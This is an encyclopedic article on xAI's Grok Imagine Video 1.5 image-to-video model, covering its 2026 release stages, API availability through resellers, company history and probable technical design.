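# Grok Imagine Video 1.5: xAI's image-to-video model of June 2026

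## Image-to-video generation and the origins of Grok Imagine

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (Video 1.5) is an AI model from xAI that turns a still image and a written instruction into a short video with sound. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company has been called SpaceXAI since July 2026. In June 2026, xAI opened the model to software developers and added a faster variant, Video 1.5 Fast, to its website and phone apps. In its announcement of the regular release, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), xAI promised "better motion, better physics, better audio, at the fastest speeds". Most of these comparisons are with xAI's previous video model, from January 2026, which came ten months after the company entered video generation through an acquisition.

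### What the model takes in and gives out

An image-to-video model generates a video that starts from a still image and is guided by a written prompt. xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026) and the company's later announcement both illustrate this with a picture of a helmet. The example request includes the name of the model, the web address of the picture, the prompt, a length of 10 seconds and a resolution of 720p. The prompt asks for a slow push-in, in which the camera moves toward its subject, while embers drift over a battlefield and the wind stirs the helmet's crest. The user gets back the web address of the finished video.

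The picture already shows the helmet's shape and material, its place in the frame and the time of day, so the prompt leaves them out. Another example, in xAI's developer documentation, animates a still of the Milky Way with an instruction that amounts to "a slow and serene time-lapse" and doesn't mention stars. Image-to-video prompts mostly describe change, such as camera movement, pacing, weather and sound, because the picture provides everything else.

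Resolution is the number of pixels in each frame of a video, and labels such as 720p give the number of pixel rows. A widescreen 720p frame measures 1280 by 720 pixels, or about 920,000 in total. A 480p frame has fewer than half as many, and a 1080p frame has two and a quarter times as many. *Grok Imagine Video*, a developer documentation page from fal, which hosts other companies' models, includes a sample clip from xAI's previous model with 145 frames at 24 per second, or just over six seconds. If Video 1.5 uses the same rate, the 10-second helmet clip has about 240 frames. The user supplied one of them, and the model had to generate the rest, along with any sound.

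Developers pay per use to reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs call it over the internet. Generating a video takes too long for an instant reply. According to xAI's documentation, the program sends a request, receives an identification number, checks at intervals whether the video is ready and then retrieves it. People who use the Grok app don't see this process, but companies that build their own video tools on xAI's model depend on it.

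In software, a preview is an early release that its maker may still change. General availability is the regular release that follows, and developers can build products on it with less worry that it will change. Video 1.5 went from preview to general availability in about two weeks.

### Why start from a picture

The main alternative is text-to-video, in which the model works from a written prompt alone. A prompt such as "a helmet on a battlefield" fits many different pictures, so the model will usually draw a different helmet each time someone runs it. A creator who likes the movement in one attempt and the helmet in another has no simple way to combine them.

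A starting image fixes the subject, composition and light before the video is generated. The creator can photograph or paint the still, or generate it with an image model, and correct it until it is right, which is faster and cheaper than correcting a video. xAI says Video 1.5 keeps detail and lighting from the input frame, so that the clip "continues the original image rather than reinterpreting it". The company also recommends this method for longer scenes. The creator prepares a still for each shot, animates the stills one by one and joins the clips. An object that looks the same in every still, such as a helmet, has a fair chance of looking the same in every shot.

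A still image determines only part of a clip. It shows one side of the helmet, so if the camera circles round, the model must make up the other side. It also doesn't show how heavy the crest is or how it should bend. The model has to invent more as the clip moves further from its first frame, which is why errors of motion and physics tend to appear late. Starting from a still also makes it harder to judge the model, because much of a clip's beauty may come from the still, and the credit for that belongs to whoever made it.

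A related technique, reference-to-video, falls between the two. The user supplies images of people, objects or places, and the model builds a new scene that keeps them recognizable without using any of the images as the first frame. xAI released Video 1.5 as an image-to-video model. TanStack's *Video Generation*, a guide for programmers who want to switch between providers, lists it for that task only, but lists the previous model for text-to-video as well.

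### From Hotshot to Grok Imagine 1.0

In early 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate still images but not video. On March 17, xAI acquired Hotshot, a startup that had begun in 2023 with a tool for generating and editing images and switched to video in 2024. Hotshot's model could generate 10-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels, according to SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025). Neither company disclosed the price. ETCentric's *With Hotshot Purchase, xAI to Bring Generative Video to Grok* (2025) quoted Musk's comment, "Cool AI video coming soon!"

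xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator for paying subscribers, in August 2025. Accounts of the first version differ. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* reported 15-second videos made from images that Grok had created. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* reported looping clips of around six seconds with synchronized sound, and said users could upload their own stills. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025) also reported that users could upload images. The six-second figure looks more likely, because xAI presented 10-second clips as new six months later.

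Tom's Guide noted that Grok Imagine, unlike Google's Veo, could not make a video from a text prompt alone. Users without an image had to generate one first and then animate it. Grok Imagine therefore started as an image-to-video product, and Video 1.5 returned to that method. Its "spicy" mode, which had made headlines, produced adult material, an early sign of the scandal over sexualized deepfakes that broke at the end of the year.

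The next version, Imagine v0.9, arrived on October 7, 2025. In a post reproduced by the Korean site Startup Recipe (2025), xAI claimed "massive upgrades from v0.1 in visual quality, motion, audio generation, and more" and made the model free on all its products. The site reported that characters could now speak or sing with matching lip movements, and that the picture could shift focus as a camera lens does. xAI would list similar improvements for Video 1.5 eight months later, again promoting motion and sound and comparing the model with its own previous version.

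Developers got access on January 28, 2026, when xAI launched the Grok Imagine API. Its video model, grok-imagine-video, could generate video from an image or from text, and could also edit existing footage by adding or removing an object, changing the season, or restyling a scene. In *Grok Imagine API* (2026), xAI cited first place on one public ranking of text-to-video models, but gave as much weight to price and latency, the wait between a request and its result. It wrote that early partners had told it that "quality alone is not enough if latency and cost make iteration painful". The argument is sensible, since few people get the clip they want at the first attempt, and it explains why xAI later emphasized speed so heavily in its claims for Video 1.5.

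xAI also published a test of editing in which human raters compared results side by side. They preferred Grok Imagine to Kling O1 in 57% of cases and to Runway Aleph, from the American company Runway, in 64.1%. The raters were judging changes to existing videos, however, so the result has little bearing on how well the model animates a still.

The consumer version followed on February 2, 2026 as Grok Imagine 1.0. It brought 10-second videos, 720p resolution and what xAI called "dramatically better audio" in a post quoted by Social Media Today (2026). Through the API, clips could run to 15 seconds, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The app now matched the length and resolution that Hotshot's model already offered when xAI bought the startup. It is unknown how much of Hotshot's technology went into Grok Imagine, because xAI disclosed nothing about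 how it built the model.

In the same post, xAI reported that Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or about 41 million a day. This was the figure that news coverage picked up most. It covers the month before version 1.0 came out, so it measures the use of earlier versions. It also counts every video generated, whether or not anyone kept it, so a user who runs a prompt ten times to get one good clip adds ten to the total. The month was January 2026, when regulators in several countries were already investigating sexualized images that people had made with Grok, and Social Media Today found the timing of the announcement odd for that reason.

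*Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unsigned web summary of the prospectus for SpaceX's stock-market listing, gives a later figure of more than 2 billion Imagine videos a month. If that is right, use grew by well over half within a few months of version 1.0, but this figure is less reliable than the earlier one because its source is an anonymous summary.

### How xAI became SpaceXAI

Also on February 2, 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced that it had acquired xAI. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, including $250 billion for xAI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk justified the merger by arguing that electricity supplies on Earth could not meet the demand from AI and that data centers would have to move into orbit. *Space-based AI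 is obviously the only way to scale* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) takes its title from his argument. The deal also included the social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025.

xAI remained a separate company under SpaceX for three months. On May 6 Musk wrote on X that it would stop operating separately and become SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX", as China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported. The company's X account did not switch to the new name until July 6. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) found the new logo on the company's website by then, though official filings had reportedly not been updated. Video 1.5 was released between the two dates, so its announcements use the name xAI, while later documents about the model use SpaceXAI.

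SpaceX went public in June 2026, the month Video 1.5 was released. Its prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), groups Grok, X and the company's AI data centers into a single AI segment. Imagine, which the prospectus defines as "our image and video generation system", is one product in that segment. In the first three months of 2026, the segment took in $818 million, made an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion, and spent a further $7.7 billion on capital investment.

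### The market in spring 2026

When xAI launched its API in January, the rivals in its ranking table were versions of two video generators, Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. Two months later, OpenAI gave up on Sora. On March 25, within days of that decision, Musk wrote, "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic," and "We are doubling down," as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported. Ten weeks later, xAI released Video 1.5 in preview.

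OpenAI's exit removed a famous name but left plenty of competition. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5* named Seedance and Veo as the direct competitors of the new model. Four families of models matter most for comparisons with Video 1.5:

- Seedance comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.
- Veo is Google's video model, and it generates sound along with the picture.
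- Kling belongs to Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps.
- HappyHorse is the work of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group.

DeepLearning.AI's article identified the link to X as what set Grok Imagine apart from the products of Google, OpenAI and Runway, because people could generate a video and post it to a large social network without leaving the site. That advantage is smaller against ByteDance and Kuaishou, which run huge video platforms, and Google, which owns YouTube. The link to X also matters little to developers who use a model through an API, and they can choose on quality, speed and price.

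## Release dates, channels and later changes

Published release dates for Video 1.5 range from May 30 to June 22, 2026, and most of them match a stage of the rollout. Voters on a ranking site saw the model's clips first, and developers got a preview a few days later. The regular release and the app version followed together in mid-June.

### The preview

The earliest date, May 30, 2026, comes from the name of a version of the model. Developers could request the preview as grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview or grok-imagine-video-1.5-2026-05-30, according to AI/ML API's *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a comparison by a company that resells access to AI models. AI companies put dates in version names so that customers can keep using one fixed version after a newer one arrives. Vercel's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a catalog entry from a company that hosts websites and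 sells access to many AI models, gives May 30 as the release date. Vercel did not announce the model until June 3, so it probably took the date from the version name.

The preview appeared on Arena around May 31, about three days before xAI announced Video 1.5. Arena is a public site where people choose between two models' outputs without knowing which model made which.

On June 3, xAI opened the preview to developers through its API. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on AI Gateway* (Chitgopekar, Korman and Zheng, 2026) announced the same day that Vercel's customers could use it too. The preview needed a starting image, but developers could generate one with another model. In the announcement's example, one of xAI's image models takes a text prompt and draws a white rabbit sprinting down a New York sidewalk. Video 1.5 then animates the rabbit darting past taxis as pigeons scatter.

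On June 4, Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects websites, added xAI's whole range of text, image, audio and video models to its service for developers, according to Noqta's *Cloudflare Partners with xAI to Bring Full Grok Model Suite* (2026). xAI and Vercel had both offered the Video 1.5 preview the day before. Noqta also reported that Cloudflare's post about the deal drew nearly 500,000 views within hours.

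### What Cloudflare offered

Cloudflare and Vercel each offer a service called AI Gateway, which sits between a developer's program and the companies that run the models. With Cloudflare's gateway, the program sends every request to Cloudflare, which passes it to the right company, records it and adds the cost to a single bill. Without a gateway, a developer who wants a language model from OpenAI and a video model from xAI needs an account with each company. Each account has its own bill and its own key, a secret code that the program sends with every request to show who is paying.

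On May 21, two weeks before the Grok models arrived, Cloudflare introduced one API that let customers use models from any provider without managing separate provider keys, according to its *Changelog* (2026). On June 5, the day after the xAI deal, Cloudflare also let customers set a budget. The gateway blocks further requests once they reach it.

LatestLY's *xAI Deepens Partnership with Cloudflare* (2026) contradicted this, reporting that developers still needed a key from xAI. That is almost certainly a mistake. Cloudflare's documentation page for the model, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, includes a sample response that lists the key's source as "Unified", the name of Cloudflare's shared billing. In September, Cloudflare also added a setting that makes the gateway refuse any request that does not use the customer's own key, which would be unnecessary if every request already required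 an xAI key. LatestLY may have mistaken this option for a requirement. Its article also calls xAI's video model "Grok Aurora", a name that xAI did not use in its announcements of Video 1.5.

Vercel offered much the same convenience, and Vercel promised to charge xAI's own prices with no markup.

### Listings that did not match the preview

xAI asked for a starting frame for the preview, and AI/ML API marked text-to-video as not yet supported. Cloudflare also labeled the preview an image-to-video model, but described it as one that "generates, edits, and extends videos from text and image inputs", so a developer could reasonably have concluded that a written prompt was enough.

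The sentence probably came from an older page, since Cloudflare uses the same words for xAI's previous model, where they are accurate. The settings on the preview's page are also somewhat inconsistent. The resolution options stop at 720p, which was xAI's limit, but a separate list of frame sizes goes up to 1920 by 1080.

It is less clear whether the preview accepted video as input. AI/ML API listed both images and video, but xAI mentioned only a still image in its announcement. Extending a clip requires existing video, so Cloudflare may have been right about video input.

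Vercel's material had similar problems. The sample code in its catalog entry uses the prompt "A serene mountain lake at sunrise" without an image. The same prompt appears in Vercel's *Grok Imagine*, its page for the previous model, which can generate video from text alone. Vercel also advertised expanded support for reference images in the 1.5 preview. But xAI's documentation described reference-to-video as unsupported on 1.5 until about August 1, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), an independent log of changes to that documentation. xAI's documents are a better guide than resellers' catalogs to what the preview could do in June.

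### General availability: June 16 or June 17

xAI dated its announcement of the regular release June 16. Tech Dev Notes, however, recorded the model's change of name, from grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview to grok-imagine-video-1.5, at 04:17 UTC on June 17.

The two dates refer to the same evening in California. The log's previous entry is from 02:17 UTC, so xAI probably edited its documentation in the two hours between the two entries. California is seven hours behind UTC in June, which puts the edit between 7:17 and 9:17 p.m. on June 16. xAI may have switched on the model itself slightly before or after it changed the documentation.

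The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) reproduced xAI's launch post from X with the date June 17, which a reader in Europe or Asia would have seen. Jinju Hong, a reporter for the Korean site Digital Today, cited a Japanese report of June 18. Vercel's catalog gives June 22, presumably the day the regular release reached its gateway.

Little changed for developers besides the name. Prices and rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer can send in a given time) stayed the same. xAI did not say whether it had altered the model itself since June 3. This matters for judging the model's quality because people who voted on or tested Video 1.5 in early June were using the preview. Any differences were probably small, since two weeks is a short time to retrain a video model.

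Hong reported that xAI had discontinued the preview, but Vercel still had it in its catalog on July 8. In late November, Vercel was telling customers who had tested their products on the preview that they could keep using it while they moved to the regular release, which it recommended for finished products. Both names may have led to the same model by then.

### Video 1.5 Fast and the new tools in the app

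In June, xAI released Video 1.5 Fast only on its website and phone apps, while developers got the standard model. xAI's claim to have almost doubled generation speed applied to Fast, so developers could not assume that the API model would be quicker. Because the models differed, a clip made in the phone app in June is weak evidence about the API model, and vice versa.

xAI does not seem to have announced Fast for the API at any later point. Its update of July 31 again named grok-imagine-video-1.5 as the video model for developers. There is one hint of a change in the autumn. Vercel's *xAI models*, a catalog of what the company offers from xAI, had by November 7 gained another video model, dated October 1. Its lowest price per second is a quarter of Video 1.5's. The charge for each input image is the same as for Video 1.5, and both models have three price levels for output. A cheaper version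 of Video 1.5 would fit that pattern, and Fast is an obvious candidate, but prices and a date are not enough to identify it.

Along with the two models, xAI promised three additions to Grok Imagine "over the next few days":

- Projects group a user's work in the left sidebar.
- Parallel agents let a user run several prompts at once without waiting for each video to finish.
- Library search finds images and videos that the user has already made.

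All three features help people who make many attempts at a shot. Running four prompts side by side lets a user compare four results after roughly the wait for one, although each clip is no faster to generate. Search and projects make it easier to find the good attempts, particularly when a longer film needs dozens of clips.

### The July 31 expansion

Video 1.5 was officially an image-to-video model for its first six weeks on general release. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), published on July 31, announced the addition of text-to-video, reference images, voice references and native 1080p, though not for everyone at once. The table combines this announcement with the changes that Tech Dev Notes logged in xAI's documentation on August 1.

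| Feature | Grok website and apps | API |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Available on the web, iOS and Android | Available, at up to 1080p |
| Native 1080p | Available on the web, iOS and Android | For text-to-video and image-to-video only |
| Image references, up to seven per video | First for US subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus, on the web and iOS | Available, at up to 720p |
| Voice references | First for US subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus, on the web and iOS | On request, for trusted partners in the US; up to three preset voices |

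xAI said that references would reach all of its subscription tiers within days. Text-to-video combines xAI's image generation with image-to-video, so xAI now did for the user what Vercel's rabbit example had shown developers how to do in June.

Users can also supply reference images, each of which, in xAI's words, "locks one thing in place", such as a face, a product or a location. The company's example puts a man in a podcast studio. The user can replace the studio image and keep the man, or replace the man with a woman and keep the studio. With a single starting frame, the user would have to make a new still for each combination.

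xAI's sample request shows the difference in practice. It uses the same picture of a helmet as the June announcements, but now as a reference. The request also specifies a widescreen shape. An image-to-video clip takes its shape from the starting image unless the developer overrides it, and overriding it stretches the image, according to Vercel. With references there is no starting image, so the developer can choose the shape freely.

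The 720p cap makes references less useful for finished work. For the sharpest picture, a filmmaker has to use a starting frame or a text prompt instead, which gives less control over recurring characters and places. The alternative is to generate at 720p with references and upscale the result in other software.

"Native" 1080p means that the model generates video at full resolution instead of enlarging a smaller video. Vercel's page listed 1080p among the model's resolutions on July 8, more than three weeks before xAI's announcement. That earlier option may have been enlarged 720p video, or Vercel may have listed the resolution before xAI supported it.

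Voice references had the tightest limits. xAI promised "the same face and the same voice in every scene", which would help people who make stories from separate clips keep a character's voice consistent. In the API, however, developers could choose only from the ready-made voices that xAI also uses for its text-to-speech service, and could not upload a recording. A studio could therefore give a character a consistent voice, but not the voice of a particular actor. The rule also makes it harder to imitate a real person without permission, although xAI gave no reason for it in its announcement.

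After the expansion, xAI rewrote its documentation around Video 1.5, which replaced the previous model in most examples. The documentation listed text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video as tasks for Video 1.5, but not editing existing footage. This is one reason for a developer to keep using the previous model, which Vercel still offered in late November. Vercel also still advised customers with no starting image to use the previous model, four months after Video 1.5 had gained text-to-video.

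### The September update

On September 5, the Grok account on X announced an upgraded "Imagine Video 1.5 agent" for the web, iOS and Android. It promised higher quality and better storytelling, said the agent "excels at connecting multiple shots together with greater continuity", and credited xAI's Image 2.0 model. Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop that also covers Musk's companies, concluded in *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) that xAI had rebuilt the video model with Image 2.0 as its "underlying generation engine".

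The evidence better fits a simpler explanation, in which an agent uses Image 2.0 to draw the stills and Video 1.5 to animate them. An agent here is software that turns a user's request into a plan and calls on other models to carry it out, so it could automate the shot-by-shot method that xAI already recommended. *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (iClarified, 2026) reported that Image 2.0, which makes and edits still images, launched in August with precise editing, smart resizing and better lettering. Better stills would improve both the look of a film and the continuity between its shots, even if the video model stayed the same.

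xAI also named no new video model for developers in September, and Vercel's catalog has none from xAI dated between June 22 and October 1. The update therefore probably improved what people could make in the app without changing what developers got when they called Video 1.5 through the API. Clips made in the app after September 5 are weaker evidence of what Video 1.5 can do than earlier clips, because Image 2.0 and the agent may have improved them.

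### The November layoffs

In November, SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to people familiar with the situation cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They had belonged to the SpaceX Super Intelligence group and lost their jobs within about a week.

TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese news brief of November 13, added that a few employees had stayed to keep the product running. Grok Imagine was still available, but its future was uncertain without a dedicated team. The brief also reported that the company was moving resources to AI coding tools and its AI agent, Grok Bot. The brief summarized earlier reporting, so it does not independently confirm the layoffs. SpaceXAI does not appear to have commented on them publicly.

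If the reports are right, the company's priorities had changed quickly. In March, Bloomberg Law had reported Musk's promise to double down on video. Less than eight months after he made it, most of the people who would have built the next version were gone.

Developers saw no immediate interruption. In late November, Vercel was still selling Video 1.5, now under SpaceXAI's name, and recommending it for new products. SpaceXAI does not appear to have announced a successor to Video 1.5. Image 2.0 is an image model despite its higher number, and the September update kept the name Video 1.5. The video model that Vercel dates to October 1 is more likely a budget version than a new generation, given its low price.

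## What is known about how the model works

xAI has said far more about what Video 1.5 does than about how it does it. The company's announcements and documentation reveal a few design choices, and an engineer who worked on earlier versions has described how companies usually build such models. Everything beyond that has to come from comparable models whose makers published their methods.

### What xAI has disclosed

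In its June announcement, xAI wrote that effects, ambience and dialogue come out "in the same pass". This probably means that the model generates picture and sound together, though it could mean only that it generates the three kinds of sound together. In January, xAI had called Grok Imagine a "video-audio generative model", which suggests that a single model produces both, with no second model adding a soundtrack to finished video.

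Text-to-video on Video 1.5 starts with a still from xAI's image generator, so the result depends partly on a different model. xAI may have chosen this route for quality, because Video 1.5 can apparently produce an opening by itself. By November 2026, xAI's developer documentation page *Reference-to-Video* said that users could supply only the last frame of a clip and have the model generate everything before it. It also listed a limit of 14 reference images, up from seven, and introduced keyframes, which are images that the video must pass through at chosen moments.

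xAI does not appear to have published a technical paper on Video 1.5, or a model card, the document in which AI companies describe a model's training, tests and limits. The developer page for the model from xAI lists text, images and audio as inputs, video as output, and then prices and rate limits. It does not give the model's architecture or its size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

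The training data is equally unclear. In its *Image & Video Overview*, xAI promises not to train on media that customers generate through the API, but it doesn't identify any data it does use.

### The Aurora claim

Several companies that sell access to the model say more about its architecture. Atlas Cloud's guide, *Grok Imagine Video v1.5 Image-to-Video*, attributes Video 1.5 to an xAI engine called Aurora. It describes Aurora as autoregressive and as a departure from diffusion, the more common method. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it, as a chatbot does when writing a sentence. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it, usually working on the entire clip at once.

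ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Video* uses the name Aurora for what appears to be the previous model. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Activant Capital, calls Grok Imagine the clearest example of autoregressive video generation and attributes Grok Imagine's distinctive look partly to Aurora.

xAI introduced Aurora as a generator of still images. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes a network "trained to predict the next token from interleaved text and image data", where a token is a small unit of text or image. The announcement covers drawing and editing pictures and does not mention video or sound. Atlas Cloud describes the engine behind Video 1.5 in nearly the same words, but adds video and audio to what the engine predicts.

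xAI does not make that addition in any of its three announcements of Video 1.5, or in its January announcement of the previous model. A banner that the company later placed on the Aurora announcement directs readers to the Grok Imagine API under the words "A newer model is available". A newer model can inherit an older design, so this does not settle the matter. But the claim has no visible support from xAI, and it probably spread because resellers stretched a description of one product to cover another.

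The image generator that draws the first frame for text-to-video may be derived from Aurora. If so, Aurora would supply only the still image, and something else would generate the motion.

### Ethan He's account

The fullest public account of xAI's video work comes from Ethan He, who joined the company in mid-2025 and has since left. He had previously worked on Cosmos, NVIDIA's open family of video models for robotics. In a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Video Agent models are next*, he recalled that the team started with no infrastructure, data or model. A few engineers then built Grok Imagine 0.9 in three months, which is consistent with its release in October 2025.

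The account fits less well with the version subscribers received in August 2025, which already made videos with sound, according to TechRadar. Ethan He called 0.9 the first model and did not explain which model the August release used. He also believed that 0.9 was the first model to generate audio and video together at large scale. Whether it was depends on what counts as large scale, since Google's Veo 3 had offered synchronized sound since May 2025.

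Credit for the work is also uncertain. The podcast's introduction calls Ethan He "the guy who led it", which probably gives him more credit than he claimed. He described a group of engineers building the first model together. He then moved to post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training, and helped build reference-to-video and video extension. The team he said he led was a small one working on world models, which generate video in real time and respond to the user's actions.

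In an interview, Ethan He declined to comment on xAI's specific methods and took his examples from Cosmos. He also declined to comment when the interviewer suggested that Grok's image generator was not a language model with a diffusion component attached. The interview is therefore good evidence about normal practice but only indirect evidence about xAI.

The indirect evidence leans toward diffusion. Ethan He described diffusion transformers as the usual choice for generating images and video. (A transformer is the type of network behind chatbots, which relates every token to every other.) He attributed the speed of Grok's image generation to distillation, which he had earlier explained as a way to reduce the number of diffusion steps, and to xAI's engineers, who made the models run efficiently. An xAI engineer would have had little reason to give that answer if the company had abandoned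 diffusion.

### Training on captions and pictures

A video model needs footage paired with text that describes it, but few videos on the internet come with good descriptions. Ethan He told Latent Space that a video of mountains may be titled "I'm so happy today". Developers therefore write captions for their training videos. For Cosmos, human labelers had to describe a clip so fully that a blind person could picture it. A model that understands images can then learn from these descriptions and caption the remaining videos.

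Developers usually train video models first on still images, which take much less computation to process than videos. They can teach the model a wide vocabulary from a billion captioned pictures, then train it on a smaller number of videos to learn movement. This order suits a company with an image-to-video product, but it is not known whether xAI followed it for Video 1.5.

Training still requires a huge amount of data. Ethan He roughly estimated that a billion videos of five megabytes each take up five petabytes, and that the compressed copies used in training take up about as much again. He put the total cost in the range of a medium-sized language model. Cosmos trained on tens of trillions of visual tokens.

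He said the biggest gains in quality often came from finding small bugs in the data and training pipelines, and that new algorithms mattered less. xAI released Video 1.5 only four months after Grok Imagine 1.0. Cleaner data and more training could explain its better motion and sound without any change of architecture.

Better language models could also explain some of the improvement. Video models take prompts literally. Given only the word "cat", one may show a motionless cat on a white background, because the prompt describes neither setting nor movement. Many systems therefore have a language model expand the prompt into a detailed description first. The Cosmos video model had 7 billion parameters, and the language model that rewrote its prompts was larger. Ethan He now thinks that most progress in video comes from language models. xAI's announcements of Video 1.5 do not mention a prompt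 rewriter, but if the service has one, users who compare Video 1.5 with the previous model are also comparing two rewriters.

### Compressing the video

Video contains too many pixels for a transformer to handle directly, so most developers first train a compressor, called a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns blocks of pixels into short lists of numbers called latents. The main model works only on latents, and the second half of the VAE turns its output back into pixels.

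Ethan He gave the example of a VAE that compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames into one latent. He was almost certainly referring to the VAE in Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba. Video compresses well over time because neighboring frames are usually almost the same.

The table applies that ratio to a six-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second, the frame rate Atlas Cloud lists for Video 1.5. The last row assumes that the transformer groups each two-by-two block of latents into one token, as many open models do.

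| Unit | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 6 × 24 | 144 |
| Pixels | 144 × 1280 × 720 | 132,710,400 |
| Latents | 36 × 160 × 90 | 518,400 |
| Tokens | 36 × 80 × 45 | 129,600 |

The clip has 256 times as many pixels as latents. The amount of data shrinks by less, because each pixel has three color values and each latent holds more numbers, typically 16. With 16 numbers per latent, the clip shrinks from about 398 million numbers to 8.3 million, a factor of 48.

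Compression is essential because a transformer compares every token with every other. With 129,600 tokens, each attention layer compares nearly 17 billion pairs every time it runs. A 1080p clip of the same length has 2.25 times as many tokens and about five times as many pairs.

None of these ratios is documented for Video 1.5, but two details hint at stronger compression in time. xAI says that keyframes snap to a grid of a third of a second, which is eight frames at 24 frames per second. If each latent covered eight frames, the model could place a pinned image only at eight-frame intervals. The sample clip from the previous model on fal's website had 145 frames, or one plus 18 groups of eight. Many open VAEs produce frame counts of this form because they encode the first frame separately and compress the rest in groups.

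With groups of eight, the six-second clip would need about 65,000 tokens. That is close to the rate for Cosmos, which used 50,000 to 60,000 tokens for five seconds. But the spacing and the frame count also have more ordinary explanations. A third of a second is a convenient spacing for users, and a six-second clip has 145 frames if it includes a frame at both ends. That count also fits groups of four.

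### Diffusion and flow matching

Once a developer has latents, the model must learn to generate new ones. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion that many recent video models use, has a simple training procedure. Let $x$ be the latents of a real clip and $\epsilon$ an equally large array of random noise. The procedure picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

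At $t = 0$ the mixture is the clean clip, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the conditions $c$, such as a caption and a starting image. Its task is to predict the direction that leads from the clip to the noise, which is $\epsilon - x$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x)\,\big\|^2$$

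For example, suppose the clean value is 2, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is then 1.25, and the correct direction is −3. Subtracting a quarter of −3 from 1.25 gives 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, the clean value.

To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and repeats this correction in small steps. A single large step would produce a blur, because many different clips are compatible with the same noise and the network predicts roughly their average. After each small step, the mixture is a little less noisy and fits fewer clips, so the next prediction is sharper. The steps gradually narrow the possibilities to one clip, which is also why the same prompt gives different results when the starting noise changes.

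The formula has no term for gravity, weight or momentum. A diffusion model can make a heavy helmet crest sway believably only if it has learned how such things move from its training footage and captions. xAI's claim of better physics therefore doesn't imply that Video 1.5 contains a physics engine, and only tests of its output can show how much the model has learned.

### Generating in sequence

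An autoregressive video model produces a frame or a short chunk, then uses it as the basis for the next. This makes it easier to generate long videos and to respond to a user who changes the instructions halfway through. The main drawback, according to Activant Capital, is that small errors accumulate. If a face comes out slightly wrong in one chunk, the next chunk starts from that flawed face.

Diffusion over a whole clip avoids that problem because every moment can influence every other during generation. It also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the length of a clip doubles the number of tokens and roughly quadruples the number of pairs of tokens. The 15-second limit on Video 1.5 would make sense for such a model, but xAI could also have chosen it to control costs or waiting times.

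A video model can combine autoregression and diffusion by generating chunks of video in order and using diffusion to produce each one. Such a model could still accurately be called autoregressive, so even if xAI said Video 1.5 was autoregressive, the model might also use diffusion.

Extending a finished clip also involves generating in sequence. A common method is to use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. One frame doesn't contain a speaker's voice, or a person who left the scene earlier, so voices and faces can change, and quality drops after a few rounds. Ethan He told Latent Space that Grok Imagine's extension feature used all of the previously generated video as context. xAI's *Video Overview*, from May 2026, covers the feature on the previous model and mentions only that it continues a video from its last frame. Both accounts may be accurate, because new footage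 can start from the last frame while the model also uses the earlier footage.

Keeping all of that history takes a lot of computation, because 50 seconds of video is about 500,000 tokens at the Cosmos rate. Ethan He mentioned a published method, FramePack, that keeps the latest second in full and compresses earlier footage more heavily the older it is, so the total number of tokens stays fixed. It is not known how xAI handled the problem.

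### Holding the first frame

An image-to-video model must treat one frame as fixed. The simplest way to do this in a diffusion model is to encode the starting image as latents and keep them free of noise, while the rest of the clip starts as noise. The network can then use the clean frame at every step as it denoises the others. A second method attaches the image's latents to the noisy ones as extra channels, along with a mask that marks which frame is given. The model learns to continue from the first frame by training on clips in which that frame is visible.

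Either method could preserve the input frame's detail and lighting, as xAI claims Video 1.5 does, but not necessarily for long, because the model has to generate every detail again at each later moment.

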